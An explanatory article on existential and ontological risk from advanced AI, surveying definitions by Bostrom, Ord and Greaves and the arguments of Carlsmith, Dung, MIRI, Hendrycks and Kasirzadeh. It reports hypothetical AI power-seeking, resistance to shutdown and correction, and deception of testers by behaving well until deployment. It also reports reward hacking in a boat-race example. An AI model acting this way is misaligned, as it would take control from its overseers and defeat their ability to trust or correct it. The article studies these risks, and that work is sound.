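# Existential and ontological risks from advanced AI: what researchers claim and how the claims have been assessed

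## What "existential risk" and "ontological risk" mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have argued that this possibility deserves serious attention. Others consider it remote, or a distraction from harms already under way. A smaller body of writing concerns the danger that people survive, perhaps comfortably, while AI destroys or alters what makes them human. Some authors call this danger ontological, after ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what kind of thing it is.

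### The kind of AI at issue

Both worries are mostly about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. The term covers systems that nobody has built yet, so many claims about advanced AI are partly forecasts. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else would not qualify.

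Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Alignment in this sense guarantees little to people whose values the system doesn't follow, since a system aligned with a tyrant would serve the tyrant. Misalignment does not require malice. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a hypothetical superintelligence whose designers mistakenly made a subgoal its overriding goal. When people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing the person who asked.

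### From Butler to the 2023 statement

The worry is older than the electronic computer. Vold and Harris begin its history with the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, wrote that people should expect intelligent machines to "take control" eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, came closer to the modern idea of misalignment in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that if people start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design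 a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine this capable would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Burden treats all this as speculation and says more rigorous work began in the 2000s, when researchers started to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected the arguments and brought them to a wide audience when neural networks had begun to improve quickly. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,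 the two most-cited computer scientists. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, which led some critics to suspect a public relations exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. The statement gives no argument or probability, and it mentions only extinction, whereas most academic definitions of existential risk cover much more.

### How Bostrom, Ord and Greaves define existential risk

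An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so its definition depends on which events count as existential catastrophes. In 2002, Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope could be personal, local or global. Intensity could be endurable, if the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, if they die or suffer irreversible damage to the life they hope for. In this scheme, existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

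The word "risk" in this definition depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk of its day because those present had to assign the disaster some probability. Someone who calls AI an existential risk in this sense is claiming only that present evidence does not rule out a catastrophe. That is a weak claim, and most of the dispute is about how likely such a catastrophe is.

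A decade later, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The new definition covers risks that threaten either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential for "desirable future development". Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as it could ever have.

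The revision changes how at least one case is classified. Suppose humanity agreed to stop having children, and suppose Arthur Schopenhauer was right that it is better not to exist. The resulting extinction would not be an existential disaster under Bostrom's 2002 definition, because that definition rests on the assumption that being alive is not the worse option. It would be one under the 2013 definition, which includes every premature extinction, even one that some theory of value would judge benign.

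In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition of existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's later definition. Ord's definition covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's broader phrase.

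Both definitions depend heavily on what "potential" means, as Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, shows. On one reading, which Ord considers in a note, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading by imagining a global dictatorship whose technology will almost certainly keep it in power until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that it is overthrown. Because the regime might fall, the best future is still possible. The reading therefore implies that humanity has lost no potential and that no existential catastrophe has occurred, which Greaves rejects.

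Her alternative is expected value: the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, to put simple numbers on it, that a free future is worth 100, that the dictatorship is worth 0, the same as immediate extinction, and that before the takeover a free future looked certain. The takeover leaves the value of the best possible future at 100 but cuts the expected value from 100 to 1. Greaves's test for an event C is then:

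E(before) − E(given C) > α × [E(before) − E(given extinction)]

E is the expected value of the future, "extinction" means humanity dies out at once and painlessly, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90% for α but would also accept 50%. The dictatorship easily qualifies, with a loss of 99%.

Greaves adds two conditions. First, the event must cause the drop in expected value, not just reveal it. If a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent and its subjects find out years later, their discovery makes the outlook far bleaker, but the catastrophe was the takeover. Second, the loss must be permanent. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Without the word "permanent", the definition would also cover a case in which a sadist creates and tortures a vast number of people this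 century, then dies, and life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the value of the whole future, but Greaves excludes the case because, she says, the realistic scenarios all involve lasting loss. Vold and Harris note, however, that some definitions include "suffering risks", in which suffering vastly exceeds everything that has so far occurred on Earth.

The permanence condition does not quite fit the dictatorship, because if the 1% chance is realised, the loss will not have been permanent. Greaves would describe such a history as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises expected value as dramatically as the takeover lowered it. That answer works only if "permanent" means something like "very probably permanent, given the evidence at the time".

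All of these definitions depend on ethical judgments. Greaves measures other disasters against premature extinction, and concedes that this doesn't work for anyone who thinks extinction would not be enormously bad. Some people hold that view, for instance because they give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. She suggests that even they are likely to want a word for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

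### Three endpoints, and disasters that fall short of them

The definitions cover more than extinction, so anyone making an argument about AI has to specify which outcome they mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis that gives no probability estimates, distinguishes three outcomes.

- **Extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
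- **Irreversible collapse of civilisation**: people may survive, but they have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery would not have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies.
- **Permanent disempowerment**: humanity has lost real influence over its long-term future, along with any realistic means of regaining it. People might still be numerous and prosperous.

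Ord makes a similar division between a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues in a terrible form. Dystopia and disempowerment overlap but are not the same. The subjects of a permanent human tyranny live in a dystopia, but the tyrants are humans who still direct events. If AI systems governed people kindly and permanently, those people would be disempowered but not miserable.

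Whether that second future is an existential catastrophe depends on what we value as well as on what AI does. If only welfare matters, a contented population under AI rule has lost a great deal only if it could otherwise have been far happier or far larger. If self-government matters in its own right, the loss may be enormous even if life is pleasant. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classing disempowerment as existential involves judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they serve.

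All three endpoints differ from a global catastrophe that humanity recovers from. In 2002, Bostrom gave the examples of a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years. He called both "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, but added that the word does not mean acceptable. Ord excludes even new dark ages, terrible as they would be, unless they permanently destroy humanity's potential.

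The insistence on permanence goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild, while extinction would end everything that might have followed. Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent at least 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) lives of normal length, if the Earth would otherwise stay habitable for another billion years and could sustain a billion people at a time.

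The reasoning depends on counting the lives of future people as heavily as those of people alive now. Bostrom states that assumption openly, and Greaves notes that "person-affecting" approaches, which judge how bad an outcome is by its effects on particular people, may not support the same conclusion. Someone who rejects the assumption can still fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, but would see a much smaller difference between a disaster that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone.

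The distinctions also determine what evidence each claim needs. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy does not by itself show that it could end civilisation. Civilisation could also collapse without humans going extinct, because people live all over the world and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. Claims of irreversibility need their own support, because a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later. Disempowerment, unlike the other outcomes, need not begin with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one route in which people hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until the institutions through which they could take those decisions back no longer work. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people often delegate while keeping the power to change the arrangement.

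### What "ontological" adds

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, briefly introduces ontological risk in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). After discussing whether people could control a superintelligence and whether its goals would stay consistent with human values, Chesterman adds to these "operational dangers" an ontological one, "the erosion of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans hold a unique rank because they alone have some capacity, such as reason. Chesterman argues that if intelligence stops being uniquely human, moral and legal orders that assume it is uniquely human will need reinterpreting.

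Writers use the term "ontological risk" loosely, without a settled definition. The danger Chesterman describes is to a belief about humans and the institutions built on it. In its main and wider sense, ontological risk is the risk that AI destroys or changes what human beings are, in their capacities, standing or purposes, even if they survive. Either can happen without the other. People might lose confidence that they are special but remain as capable as before, or they might lose the habit of reasoning for themselves while still believing in the unique dignity of human reason.

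Ontological risk is unrelated to the "ontological crises" in artificial agents that the researcher Peter de Blanc described in 2011, which concern what a machine's goals mean rather than what happens to people. Such an agent has a model of the world, called its ontology, and a goal that refers to things in the model. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything definite. For example, a machine tasked with protecting solid objects might adopt a physics of fields and particles in which nothing corresponds neatly to a solid object. It would then have to reinterpret its goal before it could plan.

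Ontological risk is easily confused with the separate question of which beings count as "us". Bostrom and Greaves both answer that question broadly. Bostrom holds that if humans evolved or redesigned themselves into another species, the change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently preventing any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves goes further and holds that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Whether such successors would be a continuation of humanity is still a question about who counts as "us". Ontological risk in the main sense concerns what happens to humans, and it arises even when nobody doubts who the humans are.

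Both questions arise if AI replaces humans. A future of flourishing artificial minds and no humans might not count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but it would be a total loss for anyone who cares about human beings as the particular creatures they are. AI might also weaken people's capacities or sense of purpose for several generations before they recovered. That would be a serious ontological harm but not an existential catastrophe, because it would be temporary.

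## The case that misaligned AI could take power from humanity

The best-known argument that AI poses an existential risk concerns systems that people build and then fail to control. Its shortest form has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine this version in *AI Survival Stories* and identify four main ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have one.

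Catastrophe follows only if all four of these protections fail. The three philosophers want sceptics to say which of the four they are counting on. That helps locate a disagreement, but it doesn't show that any of the four will fail, so the philosophers have to argue against each separately. They also set a demanding standard by asking whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. A ban that held for a century and then collapsed would not meet that standard unless another protection had taken its place.

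They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The term doesn't include a future in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

### Why a wrong goal would lead to a struggle for power

A powerful AI would not necessarily be destructive, so defenders of the argument rely on two theses set out by Bostrom to explain why it might be. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a goal pursued for its own sake. It counters the hope that a very intelligent machine would work out the right way to behave and then behave that way. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that an AI might be able to write good ethics papers without being motivated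 to act on them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues that useful AI systems will probably have to understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it.

Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Whether AI will actually have bad goals depends on how people build it.

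Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful. Carlsmith takes his list of such means from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Pursuing any of these can bring an agent into conflict with people who want to correct it or switch it off.

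Without instrumental convergence, misaligned AI might do serious harm and still pose no existential risk. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, in certain storms, supplies only one of them. People might die, but humanity's future would be safe. The risk would be greater if the system hacked into other computers to plan its supply better, or resisted engineers trying to remove it. A system that seeks power can make its mistakes harder to correct, so Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking and sets aside most other kinds of misalignment.

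Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might give AI systems a habit of never considering plans that involve taking power, even if some of their goals were wrong. He doubts that this would be easy, since the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it was well able to notice. Others object that most people don't try to dominate anyone. Carlsmith replies that whether people pursue something depends on how hard it is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross a road to collect a billion dollars. This reply is reasonable, but it makes power-seeking depend on an agent's abilities, opportunities and other values. Instrumental convergence therefore supports a general expectation that capable agents with bad goals will seek power, but a much less certain prediction about any particular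 system.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI that is advanced, makes plans and is strategically aware.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
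4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with large effects, for example by causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

**Feasibility.** Carlsmith's premise concerns AI with three properties. It is advanced, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans, meaning that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model covers such matters as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans, but its model covers only the game. The premise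 would be false if any of the three properties remained unachievable or too expensive through 2070. Carlsmith chose that date so that many readers would live to see whether he was right, and his main arguments don't depend on it.

**Incentives.** Carlsmith expects people to have good reasons to build such systems, mainly because running a company, a laboratory or a military campaign takes planning in unfamiliar conditions. Planning might also emerge from training unintentionally, or be part of the most efficient way to get some other ability. He counts these cases as incentives too, just as people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if flammable wood is the only kind they can afford.

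The premise would fail if narrower tools could do nearly everything people wanted. Translation, for instance, doesn't seem to call for strategic awareness. Carlsmith adds that people have a poor record of using the way humans do a task to predict which abilities a machine will need. However, engineers could combine narrow tools into a strategic planner. One program might propose business plans, another predict their earnings and a third check that they are legal. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2025, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, the leading AI companies were explicitly trying to make their models pursue goals.

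**Alignment.** The third premise is a comparison, so it could be true even if alignment were quite possible. One difficulty is that designers usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want. When researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, it learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks. Even a perfect measure of success might not solve the problem, because a system can score well while pursuing something else. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and its designers may find out only when an arrow marks something other than the exit.

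Testing might not expose such errors in a strategically aware system, because the system would have reason to behave well until it passed the tests. Mistakes would also be harder to learn from than aircraft crashes, which engineers studied to make aircraft safer. Carlsmith compares an AI that can copy itself and resist removal to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

The premise would be false if ordinary training reliably produced systems that didn't seek power. It could also be false if developers made do with safer designs, such as systems that have only short-term goals or skills in a single field. Carlsmith thinks such designs might well help, but he worries that competition will favour general systems with long-term goals, and that methods for controlling a weak system will stop working on a stronger one.

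**Deployment.** The fourth premise depends on human decisions as well as on machines, because people may decline to use a technology that is hard to make safe. Carlsmith notes that if nobody could build a reliable aeroplane, we would expect people to stay on the ground. Competition and a larger number of developers make bad decisions more likely, since a developer who gains from releasing a system bears only part of the risk. A deceptive system might also convince careful developers that it was safe. The premise would be false if developers held back, or used their systems only in situations where the systems behaved well.

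**Scale.** The fifth premise is that the harm grows beyond a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent end of human control. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single AI takes over the world or that AI improves itself explosively, since many systems could collectively disempower humanity. The premise would be false if people contained the problem after early failures, or if they lost control and later recovered it, because the loss would then not be permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense.

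**Catastrophe.** Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always stay in charge. Someone could accept his first five premises and reject the sixth, that this disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because they think life under benevolent AI rule would be good. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would count such a future as survival if people stayed free in their private lives. The same future could satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, leaving the sixth in dispute. In 2021 he put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

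### Neither malice nor consciousness

These premises do not assume that AI would hate people. The early *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that artificial agents would not automatically acquire fairness, compassion or a lust for power. Conflict would arise because the agents could use things that people also need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought it more probable that a dangerous AI "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and would wipe people out in the course of doing something else.

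AI would not need to be conscious to take power, for a similar reason. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if it behaves enough like one for people to predict its actions from its goals and its picture of the world. That prediction does not depend on whether the system has experiences. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which compares possible futures according to whether AI is conscious and whether people believe it is, lists misalignment as a route to human disempowerment even where AI is not conscious. If AI were conscious, it might also retaliate for how people had treated it.

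If the danger is indifference, one might hope for AI that is indifferent in a harmless way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that this would be enough for survival. An AI interested only in obscure mathematics might leave people alone, and so might one that set off to explore space. They give four reasons not to rely on it:

- Companies will train AI workers to serve one group of people in competition with others.
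- Even an AI with harmless goals would use scarce resources and might resist human control.
- If an AI simply left, developers would build another that they could put to use.
- Present alignment methods, such as adjusting a model according to people's ratings of its answers, seem unlikely to prevent the destruction of humanity over the long term.

These reasons differ in strength. An AI that helps one company beat another is in a familiar kind of conflict, against some people on behalf of others, which doesn't threaten everyone. Competition for resources and control is the more general threat, though the three philosophers allow an exception. If AI became so dominant that people could neither challenge it nor get in its way, it would have less reason to remove them. It might leave them to live in something like a wildlife refuge, as long as it wasn't trying to use every resource it could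 reach.

### Dung's argument without superintelligence

Leonard Dung defends a similar argument, which concludes that misaligned AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that humanity will be able to build AI capable of this, so someone will build it, that at least one such system will be misaligned, and that at least one misaligned system will try to disempower humanity and succeed. Dung considers extinction the most likely result, since killing people would prevent them from interfering and an AI that no longer relied on human labour would have little reason to keep anyone alive.

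Dung argues that an AI could take power without being superintelligent. Surpassing people in only some of the fields that bring power could be enough, because the AI would also never tire and could exchange information with other systems almost instantly. It could also be copied many times. Training a leading model takes much more computing power than running it, so an organisation able to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, or even millions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this route to power "supernumerosity" and imagine millions of AIs of human ability controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy.

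Dung also stresses that many people might eventually build dangerous AI. As hardware gets cheaper and new methods spread, many companies and governments, and eventually small groups, may be able to do what one company can do today. A single misaligned system could be enough for disaster, so every developer would have to succeed at alignment. They would have to succeed at the first attempt because a disempowered humanity could not try again.

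This argument depends heavily on its definition of "capable" and its point about numbers. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. That makes the final step almost true by definition, but anyone who accepts the first step has then already accepted that people could not resist. Numbers might also favour humanity, since many aligned systems might oppose a misaligned one. Dung replies that this defence depends on several hopeful assumptions, including that a responsible developer builds advanced AI first and that its AI can stop everyone else's.

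### Catastrophe as the default outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold a much stronger view, which they set out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) presents the institute's position that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present knowledge and methods. MIRI believes that governments could still prevent this by halting development.

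MIRI first claims that nothing will hold AI at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. MIRI then argues that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing goals. If so, developers could not build an AI that solves such problems without pursuing goals.

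The main question is why those goals would be wrong. *The Problem* claims that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. This alone proves little, because developers do not pick goals at random from all possible ones. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* strengthens MIRI's case by arguing that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training. Developers who select for that behaviour would then leave the goal largely to chance. How far training narrows the range of goals is an empirical question, and how much confidence MIRI's conclusion deserves depends heavily on the answer.

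MIRI's researchers do not expect a misaligned superintelligence to reveal itself early. In *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine themselves in its position and conclude that it would avoid anything that might make people suspicious.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) gave rough probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises: 100% for incentives and for catastrophe, 95% for deployment and for scale, 90% for alignment and 85% for feasibility. He was least sure of feasibility by 2070, and he wrote that most of the hope for survival lay in having more time than he expected.

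His certainty about incentives fits his broad idea of planning. He argues that an AI that can design a molecular machine that works in the real world must have directed its thinking towards real consequences, which he counts as planning. If he is right, developers who want such abilities will get AIs that plan. Carlsmith replied that the planning might be narrow. A squirrel buries nuts for the winter without looking for every other way to survive it, and an AI might similarly design machines without noticing that gaining power would help.

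Soares thinks alignment will fail if it takes longer than the time between when the first dangerous AI is built and when someone deploys one, even if the problem is not extraordinarily difficult. He expects that period to go badly. If developers found an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, he predicts they would retrain it until the plans no longer showed up, which would hide the problem without removing it. Carlsmith expects a stronger reaction to such a discovery. He also expects researchers to have years to learn about the real problem from advanced systems that cannot yet take over.

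Soares bases his confidence about scale on the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he means an ability to wipe out humanity very quickly. He thinks the main obstacle to gaining one is the quality of an AI's thinking, and gives the example of microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. If so, an AI good enough to do a trillion dollars of damage would be close to good enough to kill everyone, and large but survivable disasters would be rare. If disempowerment takes that form, there is also little room to dispute that it is a catastrophe.

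Soares also does not expect people to learn from a survivable disaster. He called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still fail to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and even threats of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be able to cause one without being able to do something worse.

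Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI would go from useful to unstoppable. A commenter on the version of *The Problem* posted to the online forum LessWrong objected that the institute's near-certainty relies on a very fast transition, and that three years of work with nearly human-level systems would make the outcome much harder to predict. Soares had discussed the same possibility with Carlsmith. He thought that whether the final stage lasted three months or three years mattered less than how well prepared people were when it began.

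## The case that catastrophe could come through misuse, competition or gradual loss of control

Carlsmith, Dung and MIRI describe AI systems that take power against people's wishes. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing what its users ask. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) identifies four sources of danger: malicious use by people who intend harm; an AI race, in which competition can push companies and states into risks that none of them wants; organisational failure, which begins with accidents at the places that build and run AI; and rogue AI, which covers the power-seeking that worries Carlsmith.

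Their overview covers catastrophes in general, many of which humanity could recover from. Anyone who calls misuse, races or accidents existential risks therefore has to explain why the damage would be permanent.

### Misuse by small groups and by governments

In 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could give more people who want mass death the means to cause it. They repeat an estimate that about 30,000 people already have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows with that number. Attackers have the advantage, since a disease can cross the world before anyone mounts a defence. Carelessness can have the same effect as malice. If many groups hold a dangerous system, everyone is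 exposed to it even if only the least cautious group releases it.

This is a better argument for catastrophe than for extinction. In Hendrycks and colleagues' illustrative story, an engineered virus kills millions of people, a disaster from which humanity could recover. To cause extinction, a pathogen would also have to reach isolated populations and overcome every attempt to contain it. AI might help defenders too, for instance by improving early detection of outbreaks.

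Misuse by governments fits the definitions of existential catastrophe more easily. Totalitarian rulers have needed millions of people to watch and police everyone else. AI surveillance, censorship and autonomous weapons could let a much smaller group do this. Such regimes have often been most vulnerable when a dictator died, and AI could help a regime survive that transition. The result might resemble the nearly permanent dictatorship in Greaves's thought experiment, even if the AI did what its owners wanted.

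Close surveillance and tight control of AI would make terrorism harder, but would also help a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend balancing these risks by restricting access to the most dangerous systems and placing democratic checks on whoever controls them.

### Why competitors might accept risks that nobody wants

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if AI causes an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason will be that rivals could not agree to stop racing. They imagine military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of everything they care about may accept the 10% risk. If a rival reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%, nearly double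 the risk each side accepted.

The figures are invented, and the choice makes sense only to someone who thinks defeat is nearly as bad as human extinction. But governments have taken enormous risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

Competition also rewards speed, and human approval takes time. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on or retaliated. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but there might be no comparable recovery from the "flash war" that Hendrycks and colleagues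 fear, in which automated defences exchange attacks before people understand what started them.

Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months to meet foreign competition, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing hurried to match its rival Airbus and introduced an aircraft model that crashed twice within months, killing 346 people.

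Institutions also responded in these cases. A jury held Ford liable, and aviation authorities have a long record of learning from crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulation too, but before the first disaster. Whether learning afterwards would be enough depends on whether the early disasters are small enough to survive. Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about this.

Over a longer period, competition might change the AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI seems to meet these conditions, because developers build many different systems, base new models on the successful ones and sell far more of some than of others. Selection would then favour traits that extend AI's influence at people's expense, which Hendrycks and colleagues call selfish whether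 or not the AI intends anything. For example, people may refuse to switch off a system they have grown fond of.

The obvious weakness in the analogy is that people do the selecting, and most buyers want AI that obeys them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that developers who insist on the safest systems will lose business to those who don't, and that an AI that breaks rules undetected may do better than one that follows them. This is convincing for faults that customers cannot see or that harm only other people, but much less so for faults that make a product worse to use.

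### Accidents

Disasters can happen without an enemy or much competition. The space race had largely faded by the time the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that year began with a badly run safety test at a state power station. AI developers have also had small accidents. OpenAI researchers training a model to write helpful and uplifting text once reversed the sign of its reward by mistake, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

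The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) contrast his view with research on organisations that have run hazardous systems for decades without a serious incident. Good management evidently helps a great deal, but if one failure could end humanity, a few safe decades would not be enough. Critch and Krueger ask whether anyone could keep up such a record indefinitely.

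Most organisational accidents would not threaten humanity on their own, but they could make other dangers worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that cuts spending on information security to keep up with competitors, and so loses a powerful model to someone who wants to use it for harm.

### How smaller harms might add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, turns combinations of this kind into a general hypothesis. On the "decisive" view, which she considers the conventional one, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt event on a vast scale, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many lesser harms could lead to the same result in roughly five steps:

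1. Various AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society.
2. The damage spreads through the links between those parts, and some of it feeds on itself. When a government increases surveillance, for example, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance.
3. Society becomes less resilient, so it recovers more slowly and less completely from each shock.
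4. It crosses a threshold beyond which new shocks reinforce one another faster than people can repair the damage.
5. A triggering event, which a healthier society might have withstood, sets off a collapse from which nobody can recover.

Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which trivial individual emissions add up to a significant total. The comparison explains how steps that look harmless can be dangerous together, but it doesn't establish where the threshold lies for AI, which she leaves to other work.

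Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, false images and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals hijack networks of household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival American and Chinese blocs have divided the world economy between them.

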